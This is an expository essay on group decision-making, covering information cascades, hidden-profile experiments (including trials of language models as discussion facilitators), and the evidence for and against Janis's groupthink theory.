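The simplest remedy is to have some people choose before they can see what others chose. If the first ten managers decided separately and everyone then saw their choices, the eventual herd would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time instead of 20. If the first 20 decided separately, it would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Banerjee found that people who do not yet know their place in the order may all agree to such a rule. Those who turn out to be near the front end up worse off, because they have to rely on their own signals alone.

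### Slow learning and useful imitation

Even without a full cascade, a population may learn very slowly. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, call learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. When signals can be arbitrarily strong, the mistakes always stop eventually, but they may go on for so long that their expected number is infinite. Whether this happens depends on how rare very strong signals are. In the signals they study, the chance that a person's own evidence puts the probability of one of the two states below q shrinks like q^α as q approaches zero. Learning is efficient if α is less than 1 and inefficient if α is 1 or more. The case α = 1 includes evidence that is equally likely to put the probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

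They then ask whether a benevolent planner could fix this by controlling how much each person sees of earlier choices and by subsidizing one choice or the other. Wherever learning is inefficient without a planner, no such policy with a finite budget makes it efficient. If the planner tells people a lot, they rely on it, and their choices reveal little about their own evidence. If the planner tells them little, their choices reveal more but they make more mistakes. Keeping early choosers apart can therefore help, but no policy of hiding and revealing earlier choices makes learning efficient in these cases. Subsidies can do so if the planner can make unlimited offers. The planner may still pay out very little, because the offers reward people for going against the herd and few people accept them.

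Imitation by uninformed people can make a herd more informative. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who choose between a safe option and a risky one. Some know whether the risky option is good, and some find it so cheap that they always take it. The rest are uninformed and take it only if they see that the last few people all did. Their imitation makes runs of risky choices last longer. Nobody can see how long a run has lasted, but a run that someone encounters is now more likely to be a long one, and long runs contain more choices by informed people. When this effect makes several equilibria possible, the one with the most imitation is best for everyone.

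The effect disappears if people see only the one choice before theirs. It can also reverse if people first have to discover that the risky option exists. A risky choice that follows a gap must then come from someone who knew, and imitators make such gaps rarer. This happens when few people are informed and most would take the risky option anyway. So the model shows that a herd with many ignorant members may still be worth following, but it does not justify copying in general.

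### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model in an experiment. They chose one of two urns without telling the participants which. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from it and, having heard all the earlier guesses, announced which urn they thought it was. Correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

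Later work showed that people are slower to join a herd than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments, with 2,813 participants and 29,923 decisions. He used the data to estimate how often a person in each situation would have been right to go against her own signal. This estimate accounts for the fact that earlier participants may have made mistakes, which makes their choices less informative than those of perfect reasoners. To earn as much as possible, a person should drop her signal as soon as the odds against it pass 1 to 1, but the average participant did so only when they passed about 2 to 1. Most participants did not follow others in situations where doing so would have earned them more on average.

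The third filter manager faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 against her own trial. The average participant would be nearly indifferent in her place, and about half of participants might reveal their evidence by going against the first two managers. In a real experiment the first two would also make errors, which would further weaken the case for following them.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker estimated these odds. The experimenters had told participants how reliable their signals were, but Weizsäcker's estimates relied on how often the signals were right in the data, which differs from the true figure by chance. In four of the treatments, his method implied that the first person in line should go against her own signal, which cannot be right. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to simulated players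 who understood the odds correctly but sometimes chose at random, and it made these players look reluctant to follow others.

They repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one's own signal is wrong at which the average person drops it | 0.68 | 0.61 |
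| Same, as odds | about 2 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| How often people followed others when it paid to | 44% | 60% |

By this measure, participants earned 87 per cent of what they could have earned when following others was the better choice, and 93 per cent when trusting themselves was. The bias towards one's own signal remains after the correction, but it is smaller and costs people less than Weizsäcker thought. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, also found that participants gave their own information too much weight.

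### Counting the same evidence more than once

These experiments mostly test whether people join a herd, not whether they can tell how much evidence it contains. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) tested the latter in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*. Seven participants guessed publicly in turn, with signals that were right two times in three. Eight others watched and guessed privately, with signals that were right with probability 0.57, 0.67 or 0.86.

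A herd of public guesses never contained more evidence than about two private signals, so participants with the strongest signals should always have followed their own. Yet when the guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by at least four, the average participant in this group followed the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's guesses. Those with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake. When a single guess contradicted their signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than not, although the incentive to follow it was 1.75 times as strong as the incentive to ignore it. Participants with medium signals did fairly well. The participants who watched others guess divided almost equally into successful learners, people who tended to herd too much, and people who relied too heavily on their own signals.

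People seem to herd less when they are unsure how competent others are. In a further experiment, computers made the public guesses, and participants knew that the computers guessed rationally. Of the participants watching, 44 per cent herded too much, compared with 34 per cent when people made the guesses. Participants were more easily misled by guesses whose source they trusted, even though perfectly rational guessers also copy one another and so add little evidence after the first few.

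Eyster, Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker built a game in which this error is especially damaging. In each round, four people choose at once after seeing the choices from earlier rounds. Suppose that each person has one piece of evidence, worth +1 or −1, and announces the total of all the evidence she can infer. In the first round, three people announce +1 and one announces −1, for a total of +2. In the second round, all four have evidence of −1, so each announces 2 − 1 = +1. Someone in the third round who adds up the eight announcements gets +6 and feels very sure. But the eight pieces of evidence add up to −2. Each second-round announcement already includes the first-round total, so the correct total is the sum of the second round minus three times the sum of the first, or 4 − 6 = −2.

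Rational players in this game must therefore go against some of the choices they see, which economists call anti-imitation. Participants seldom did this. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes the game as one of the first settings in which seeing others' choices did harm on average. Participants would have done much better using only their own signals.

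Agranov and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result. They put 606 people, most of them in groups of eight, through repeated games. In each game, a group had 20 rounds to work out whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each ball drawn had a 60 per cent chance of matching the urn's majority colour. In one version, everyone saw the balls drawn for every member of the group. In another, they also saw one another's past guesses. The guesses added no information, since everyone had already seen all the balls drawn, and they might have encouraged people to count the same balls twice. But people guessed correctly about 5 per cent more often when they could see one another's guesses.

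The likely reason is that people make mistakes when they count, and different people make different ones. Participants almost ignored other people's guesses when the balls clearly favoured one colour, but relied on them heavily when the count was close. In those close cases, the share who chose the colour in the majority rose from 73 to 79 per cent. Copying here corrected errors in reasoning, and everyone could still see the evidence, whereas in a cascade copying hides it. Evdokimov and Garfagnini found no such benefit in an earlier experiment with pairs, which suggests that it takes more than one other person's guess to average out the mistakes.

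In other versions, participants saw only their own balls and the others' guesses. They did better than people who worked alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When all the balls were public, larger groups did better. If members learn only what others have decided, adding members may add evidence that nobody can use.

### When people herd too little and when too much

The experiments can be reconciled. People herd too little when only a few others have chosen and their own evidence is weak or middling. They herd too much when many others have made the same choice, especially if most of those others were copying and the person deciding has good evidence of her own. One simple habit could produce both errors. Suppose someone counts every earlier choice as half as strong as her own signal. After two matching choices that contradict her signal, she is undecided, when she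 should follow them. After ten, she acts as if she had seen five independent signals, when there may have been only two. This doesn't account for everything, such as why people with the weakest signals were especially stubborn in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, but it explains why people look too independent in short laboratory sequences. In real groups, people can often see far more than two earlier choices, but they seldom have any record of who was copying whom.

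Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people follow others even when it harms them. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients waiting for a kidney transplant, who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. A kidney reaches the tenth patient only if nine have refused it, so patients further down see only refusals, and only a cascade of refusals is possible. Their survey also covers an experiment in which some professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals, so experience in financial markets evidently does not make people immune.

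However, field data rarely show why people made the same choice. Patients and their doctors may refuse the same kidney because they all noticed the same defect, without anyone copying. Downloads of free software from the website CNET fall steeply as a program drops down the popularity ranking, but better programs also tend to rank higher. Researchers compared several explanations for the download pattern and concluded that cascades fitted best, which is more persuasive than the pattern alone.

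Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided the problem by running several separate online music markets, in which people could see what earlier visitors to their own market had downloaded. The songs were the same in every market, so differences in quality could not explain why a song did well in some markets and badly in others. The markets' popularity rankings had a very low positive correlation, and early choices in each market strongly affected what became popular there. It is harder to say whether listeners were mistaken, because no song is the correct one to like, and people may enjoy hearing what others are hearing.

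## Why do groups fail to use what their members know?

People in an information cascade see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them, whereas committee members can tell each other what they know. Experiments since the 1980s have found that committee members often fail to share what they know, and that they may still choose badly when they do share it.

Suppose the three directors of the water company must choose between two sites for a new well. All three know the same four points in favour of site B, and each knows two points in favour of site A that the others have not heard. Every point matters equally.

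| Director | Points for A that only she knows | Points for B that everyone knows | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | lower pumping costs, a government grant | near the main pipe, has electricity, willing seller, council support | B, by 4 to 2 |
| Engineering | steady flow in droughts, easy drilling | the same four | B, by 4 to 2 |
| Water quality | little nitrate, no farms nearby | the same four | B, by 4 to 2 |
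| All three together | all six | the same four | A, by 6 to 4 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a decision in which a group can identify the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. The directors would vote unanimously for the wrong option. Asking how confident they are wouldn't help, because all three opinions rest mainly on the same four facts. They have to share the facts themselves, and most of them, because a director must hear at least three of her colleagues' four points before she has more reasons to choose A than B.

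Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every student read all the facts, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read all of B's good points and all of A's bad points, but only two of A's good points, a different two for each student. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A, although the experimenters had warned the students that others might have different information.

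Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. In groups where every member's information favoured B, 61 per cent of students preferred B before discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. When facts were split between members, students remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion, but they had already read most of these. They did not remember significantly more of the bad points that other members could have told them about.

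In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod did a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option when information was divided among their members than when every member had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add that groups in the meta-analysis discussed much more shared information than unshared. Most of these experiments used small groups of students, many of them strangers, so the failure does not depend on the close bonds that theories of groupthink emphasise.

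### Chance, negotiation and first preferences

Shared facts may dominate a discussion simply because more people can mention them. Suppose each director mentions any point she knows with probability 0.4, whichever site it favours. A point known to one director then comes up with probability 0.4, and a point known to all three with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. On average, the discussion includes 3.1 of the four points for B and 2.4 of the six for A. A given director has an 18 per cent chance of hearing enough to change her mind. With six directors, the probability would rise to 0.95 for a point known to all but stay at 0.4 for a point known to one.

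*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing this explanation. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Process gains in group decision making* similarly concludes that groups suffer from pooling too little information rather than from a bias towards shared facts as such. Neither result proves that chance decides what people mention, since members may also choose facts that support the option they prefer.

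Another explanation, suggested by Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie in 1993, is that members treat the meeting as a negotiation between their first preferences. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an extreme case in which the members of one group said whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without mentioning any facts. One way to test the explanation is to prevent members from announcing their preferences at the start. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura, 2021) cites a comparison in which 22 per cent of groups that began by exchanging preferences found the best option, against 55 per cent of groups that did not. Early negotiation evidently does a lot of damage, but nearly half the groups that avoided it still failed to find the best option.

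Members may also hear the facts and discount them. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates and then the record of a discussion that included every fact. Participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. The record had some features of a real discussion, such as members confirming facts they shared. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) therefore replaced it with plain lists of facts about three applicants for a professorship.

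| What participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read every fact once, in a single list, and chose alone | 87% |
| Read three members' lists together and chose alone | 78% |
| Stated a preference after one list, then read the other two and chose alone | 25% |
| Read one list each, then decided in groups of three | 7% |

The people in the second and third rows read the same lists. The main difference is that those in the third had already formed a preference, nearly always for the wrong candidate. This is the clearest evidence for discounting, though each row covers only 15 to 18 people or groups. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests that people also fail to allow for how often they have heard a fact. Shared facts appeared on all three lists, but the first two rows show that this repetition did little harm to people who had not yet formed a preference.

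People can discount a fact even when they aren't defending their pride. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine a fact closely when it contradicts their view, and so find weaknesses in it, but accept a fact that fits their view without much thought.

They also estimated how much of the groups' failure could be due to discounting. Suppose three people have each seen all the facts, and each has a 25 per cent chance of being right. If they follow the majority, they will be right 16 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the 7 per cent that real groups achieved. If one member who is right always persuades the others, they will be right 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75³). Discounting could therefore account for most of the failure or for slightly less than half of it, depending on how persuasive a lone member with the right answer is.

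### How initial disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if they started out divided between B and C, because the members would have to argue. Instead, 12 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of groups in which every member's information favoured B, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers had tried to create disagreement by varying what members read, which influenced their preferences only loosely.

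Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The researchers formed the groups after people had stated a preference. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
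| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| Not a hidden profile: everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The second row shows that disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 54 per cent. The improvement came mainly from this fuller discussion. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. The experimenters could not control who would prefer the best candidate, so they could not assign people to groups entirely at random, and the results are slightly less secure than a fully randomised experiment would give. The results also concern people who really disagreed, and a critic appointed by the group may have a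 different effect.

The 62 per cent in the third row suggests that a lone member with the right answer often persuades the group but is far from certain to, so a group's prospects depend heavily on who happens to be in it. Members who all agree at the start can't tell from their agreement whether their group belongs in the first row or the last.

### Language models as facilitators

Two preregistered experiments published in 2026 tested whether a language model could help people pool what they know. In each, the model joined an online text discussion but had none of the facts about the options.

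In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member received some of the 30 facts, and every member's share favoured the same inferior city. Groups had either no help, a message encouraging them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which kept a tally of pros and cons and called on quiet members by name. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. All five members contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help.

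Their decisions did not improve. Thirty-one per cent of groups without help chose the best city, compared with 21 per cent of those that saw the message, 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 23 per cent of those with GPT-4o. These differences were not statistically significant. If the groups had added up the good and bad points raised in discussion, 60 per cent of those without help and 63 per cent of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city. Much of the failure therefore happened after members had revealed enough facts to avoid it, which neither chance nor a lack of participation can explain. Facts about the city members had initially favoured also influenced the result more than facts about the best city.

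Nicholson and colleagues report that training groups in decision-making led them to share more information but not to make better decisions. Requiring groups to rank all the options improved both information sharing and decisions, perhaps because members then had to compare their favourite with each alternative.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose between candidates for a faculty job. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too early. It sent these messages either to the whole group or privately to individual members. With each approach, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without help.

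Better pooling of information explains only part of this gain. Between them, members held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without help mentioned 1.7 of these on average, groups with private messages 1.9, and groups with public messages 2.3. Only groups with public messages mentioned significantly more than groups without help, yet private and public messages improved decisions equally. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and members of groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to all choose the same candidate. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading one dissenter in groups where the other two members were already right.

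The two experiments used different models, group sizes and rules for when to intervene, so it is hard to say why only one found an improvement. The difference in tasks probably matters most. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, group members did not all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. Judging by the pilot experiment, this makes a hidden profile much easier to solve. They also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they had little room to discount an inconvenient fact once someone had mentioned it, whereas people choosing a host city have to decide for themselves how much humidity matters.

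Groups made up only of language models also fail at hidden profiles. Babu and colleagues describe HiddenBench, a 2025 test of 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups often reached the wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one, and larger models were not reliably better. This suggests that such failures don't require fear of embarrassment. But models learn from human writing, so they may imitate the habits of embarrassed people, and their failures may also have causes that don't apply to people.

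### From a list of facts to an institution

Low motivation and forgetting are weak explanations for these results. Students may not care who becomes an imaginary president, but *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment that paid participants for good decisions and gave them all the same goals, and groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Participants in many experiments may also have forgotten some of their information, because they had to hand it in before the discussion. But in both facilitation experiments, participants could consult their information throughout, and still only about a third of the groups without help succeeded.

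A more important limitation is that most participants had never worked together. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the clues were split among members. Groups with acquaintances pooled their information, while strangers tended to just combine their opinions. Experiments on strangers may therefore exaggerate how badly an established committee would do.

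The failure rates are also weak evidence of how often real committees go wrong, because experimenters choose the facts so that the shared ones mislead. Stasser and Titus point out that if each member's facts are a fair sample of the whole, everyone will prefer the best option from the start, and the group will choose well even if members share no facts. Facts may often be widely known because they are important. Nobody has a good estimate of how many company or government decisions are hidden profiles, and it would be hard to get one because a committee that misses a hidden profile usually has no reason to suspect it.

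In other ways, laboratory groups have a much easier task than institutions. Participants receive a short list of relevant facts, and they often know that others hold different ones and that a best answer exists. They are all in the same discussion and have little to gain by keeping quiet. The water company's chemist had thousands of figures, did not know that anyone was negotiating a contract, and was not at the meeting. Members of real organisations may also be rivals, and Faulmüller and colleagues cite evidence that people who are competing are more reluctant to give up their first preference. Córdova and colleagues note that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 put much of the blame on agencies' resistance to sharing information with each other. Hidden-profile experiments leave out that obstacle and test only what happens once the people with the facts are talking to one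 another.

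## Is groupthink a real phenomenon?

Most hidden-profile experiments study strangers, but the psychologist Irving Janis worried more about close-knit groups. In 1971 he introduced the term groupthink for poor decisions by cohesive groups whose wish for agreement overrides critical appraisal. He modelled the word on the vocabulary of George Orwell's *1984* to make it sound sinister, and it soon entered textbooks and ordinary speech. Later research supports parts of his theory, especially on domineering leaders, but gives little reason to think that cohesion is the main cause or that the symptoms he listed occur together.

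### Janis's causal chain

Janis thinks, in *Groupthink*, that acceptance by a close group makes members less afraid of rejection, which could help them speak freely. But he thinks it also gives each member an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, and so to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. People then soften their criticism even in their own thinking, without deciding to hold anything back. The directors of the water company would be an example if they had all heard about the nitrate but persuaded themselves it didn't matter because they were anxious to stay united behind their contract.

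Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the theory as a sequence in which each stage leads to the next.

| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Antecedents: the group | cohesion |
| Antecedents: its organisation | insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a preferred option, no methodical procedures, members with similar backgrounds and views |
| Antecedents: its situation | an external threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low self-esteem after recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma |
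| Tendency | members seek agreement |
| Eight symptoms | illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, shared rationalisations, stereotypes of outsiders, self-censorship, illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |
| Seven defects | too few alternatives considered, too few objectives considered, no second look at the preferred option, no second look at rejected options, poor search for information, biased use of it, no contingency plans |
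| Result | a low probability of success |

Janis regarded cohesion as necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. He also thought the danger increases with a group's amiability and esprit de corps, which is a stronger claim and easier to test.

### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

On 17 April 1961, a brigade of Cuban exiles, armed and directed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Within days, Castro's forces had killed or captured almost all of them. President Kennedy had approved the plan after a series of meetings with advisers who were among the most able people in American public life. The CIA had wrongly assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army could not dislodge a small brigade, and that he could not put down uprisings. According to Janis, none of the advisers questioned these assumptions.

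Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, objected strongly in a memorandum but said little at the meetings. He later recalled their "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took him aside at a party and told him not to push his objections further because the president had made up his mind. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. At the most important meeting, the president asked the members in turn for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger.

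Janis contrasted this with October 1962, when essentially the same people responded to the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy had changed how the group worked, and Janis considered its handling of the crisis a great success. He drew much of his advice to leaders from this case and the Marshall Plan. He advised them to withhold their own preference at first, ask every member to act as a critic, bring in outside experts, and split the group up from time to time. The overlap in membership makes the comparison useful, but it also means that it provides little evidence about the effect of cohesion, since there is no sign that the group had become less close. If anything, the comparison suggests that procedures made the difference.

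The contrast may also be less sharp than Janis thought. Esser (1998) reports in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that Clark McCauley divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The group quickly agreed on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and only then carefully debated what form it should take. Qureshi (2026) argues in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the group wrongly believed the missiles were part of a Soviet plan against West Berlin, when they were a response to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. The White House also smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for favouring a peaceful settlement. If Qureshi is right, the group Janis held up as a model shared a false belief and punished a dissenter, and the crisis still ended without war.

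In 1965, Allen Dulles, a former CIA director, drafted a defence of his role in the Bay of Pigs invasion but never published it. Vandenbroucke's *The “Confessions” of Allen Dulles* found in the drafts that Kennedy and many of his close advisers had grave doubts about the plan but thought it was too far advanced to stop. This is hard to reconcile with an illusion of invulnerability.

The drafts also show a different reason for the president's mistakes. To make the invasion less visible, Kennedy had moved the landing from the town of Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs. He still believed that the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight as guerrillas, although eighty miles of often impassable swamp now lay in the way. He also wanted a landing quiet enough for the United States to deny involvement, but the plan relied on one conspicuous enough to start a revolt. Dulles and his colleagues noticed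 this contradiction and chose not to mention it because they feared an argument might harden Kennedy against the action they needed. They expected that once the fighting began he would authorise whatever was needed to succeed, as President Eisenhower had done during the CIA's 1954 intervention in Guatemala.

Dulles was angry with Kennedy's aides when he wrote this, so his complaints about the president's timidity deserve some suspicion. His admissions are more credible because they damage his own case. The CIA's inspector general also concluded in a secret report that officials had misled the White House and had "no intelligence evidence" that many Cubans would join the invaders. The National Security Archive (2026), which obtained the report's release in the 1990s, notes that the office of Richard Bissell, the operation's chief planner, wrote a rebuttal. *Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses,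 1995) puts less weight on deception and concludes that the CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed that they understood each other.

On either view, much of the failure occurred between two organisations rather than within one close group. Janis knew that the intelligence was faulty, and replied that none of the advisers questioned it. That point still holds, since anyone in the room could have looked at a map. But overwork, inexperience or deference to specialists might explain their failure to question it just as well as the wish for agreement.

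### Comparing larger sets of decisions

In 1979, Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by leading decision-makers in three of the cases Janis attributed to groupthink and the two he considered successes. As Janis's theory predicts, speakers in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more. The theory also predicts that they would be more negative about their opponents, but they were not significantly so.

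In 1992, Tetlock and four colleagues studied ten group decisions. Using historians' accounts, they rated how well a standard set of statements about group dynamics described each group, then compared the ratings with the pattern expected in an ideal case of groupthink. The results confirmed Janis's classification of his seven main cases. The researchers classified Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, which Janis had suggested as a candidate. That rescue failed disastrously, so their method did not classify every failed decision as groupthink.

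Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly each stage of the sequence was linked to the next. Seeking agreement was strongly linked to faults in organisation and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and a stressful situation. It was also strongly linked to the symptoms, which were strongly linked to the defects. This is the best evidence for the later stages of Janis's sequence, but ten decisions are very few for a model with so many parts, and the historians knew how each decision had turned out.

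McCauley's analysis shows how little a handful of cases can prove. All eight of the decisions he examined involved a cohesive group under external threat, so neither condition could distinguish the six groupthink decisions from the other two. The cases therefore cannot show whether cohesion predicts groupthink, although Esser treats them as evidence that it does not. For the other six antecedents on his list, McCauley found 21 of a possible 36 instances in the groupthink decisions (58 per cent) and 5 of a possible 12 in the other two (42 per cent). Without the Watergate cover-up, where all six were present, the figure for the groupthink decisions falls to 50 per cent.

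McCauley also found that in two groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, members went along in public without being privately convinced. This fits Dulles's description of a White House full of doubters better than it fits Janis's idea of people who suppress criticism even in their own minds.

Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth assembled a larger sample of 19 Cold War crises and found that those with more defects in decision-making turned out worse for the United States. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, looked for the sources of these defects in the same crises. The defects were associated with a lack of impartial leadership and of methodical procedures, but not with similar backgrounds or a recent failure. They were also associated with overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity, which is less surprising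 because these factors are closer to Janis's symptoms than to his causes. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, again found that the situation mattered very little, whereas the group's structure and handling of information were both related to the outcome.

### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments can separately vary cohesion and leadership, which seldom vary independently in historical cases. Esser reviewed eleven experiments, including those by Flowers, Courtright, Fodor and Smith, Leana, Richardson, and Turner and colleagues.

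| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1977 | friends or strangers; leaders trained to press their own view or to invite others' | directive leaders led to fewer proposals and fewer facts; friendship had no effect |
| Courtright, 1978 | telling members they were compatible or incompatible; instructions to argue or to cooperate | "compatible" groups told to cooperate disagreed least |
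| Fodor and Smith, 1982 | a reward for the best group; leaders with a high or low need for power | power-seeking leaders led to fewer proposals and fewer facts; the reward had no effect |
| Leana, 1985 | whether members had worked together before; directive or participative leaders | directive leaders led to fewer proposals; members who knew each other censored themselves less |
| Turner and colleagues, 1992 | the threat of public embarrassment; a shared group identity | decisions were worst when both were high and when both were low |
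| Richardson, 1994 | directive or non-directive leaders; members' tendency to conform | directive leaders led to fewer facts and more self-censorship |

Studies have given little support to Janis's claim that cohesion makes groups prone to groupthink. Three studies, including Leana's, found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In 1994, a meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues, covering nine experiments, found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data left open the possibility that cohesion does harm in large groups when it comes from members liking one another rather than from commitment to the task. Janis may therefore have been right about one kind of cohesion, but there is little evidence that keeping colleagues from becoming friends improves their decisions.

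The results for leadership are much more consistent, though they are partly a matter of definition. Aldag and Fuller point out that a group will almost inevitably consider few alternatives if its leader promotes one option and discourages discussion of others. Fodor and Smith's experiment largely avoids this objection, because they chose leaders by personality and did not tell them to restrict discussion. In Leana's experiment, members accepted a directive leader's solution but expressed less private agreement with it, so here too people went along with a proposal they had not come to believe in.

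Narrower discussion doesn't always lead to a worse decision. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) concludes that few experiments have produced the low-quality decisions supposed to characterize groupthink. Some experiments, including Flowers's, did not measure decision quality.

Perhaps the most damaging result comes from a 2000 experiment, described in Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two received significant support, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. At the usual five per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23, so seven reversals are too many to dismiss as noise. They suggest that parts of the theory are wrong, not just hard to demonstrate.

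The symptoms also don't seem to form a single syndrome. When Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari gave 197 people a questionnaire about all eight symptoms, the answers fell into four clusters. Richardson used a commercial questionnaire with five questions on each symptom, and the answers about each symptom agreed poorly. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7, the individual symptoms scored between 0.02 and 0.46. Esser suspects that this is partly because the questionnaires ask people to report what other members privately think. Poor questionnaires might hide a real syndrome, but nobody has yet found one with a better questionnaire.

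### Why the famous cases prove so little

Janis began by studying fiascoes because he wanted to find sources of error. This was a reasonable way to get ideas but a poor way to test them. If members kept doubts to themselves in nine out of ten failed decisions, but also in nine out of ten successful ones, self-censorship would not help explain the failures. Janis examined two successes, too few to estimate how common any symptom is in groups that do well.

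Hindsight bias makes the difficulty worse. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that its members had worked badly together. A researcher who knows how an invasion ended may likewise read a joke as complacency or a short meeting as suppression of debate. Growing agreement is also an ambiguous sign of groupthink. Esser and J. L. Lindoerfer found more signs of groupthink as the launch of the space shuttle Challenger approached, but Aldag and Fuller object that any group converges as it nears a decision.

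The theory is also easy to adjust to fit contrary evidence. Bertram Raven studied twelve members of President Nixon's circle during Watergate and found that they were loyal to Nixon but did not particularly like one another. Janis replied that the real decision-making group was a core of five, who were cohesive at the time. He may have been right, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can redefine the group after seeing which members got along.

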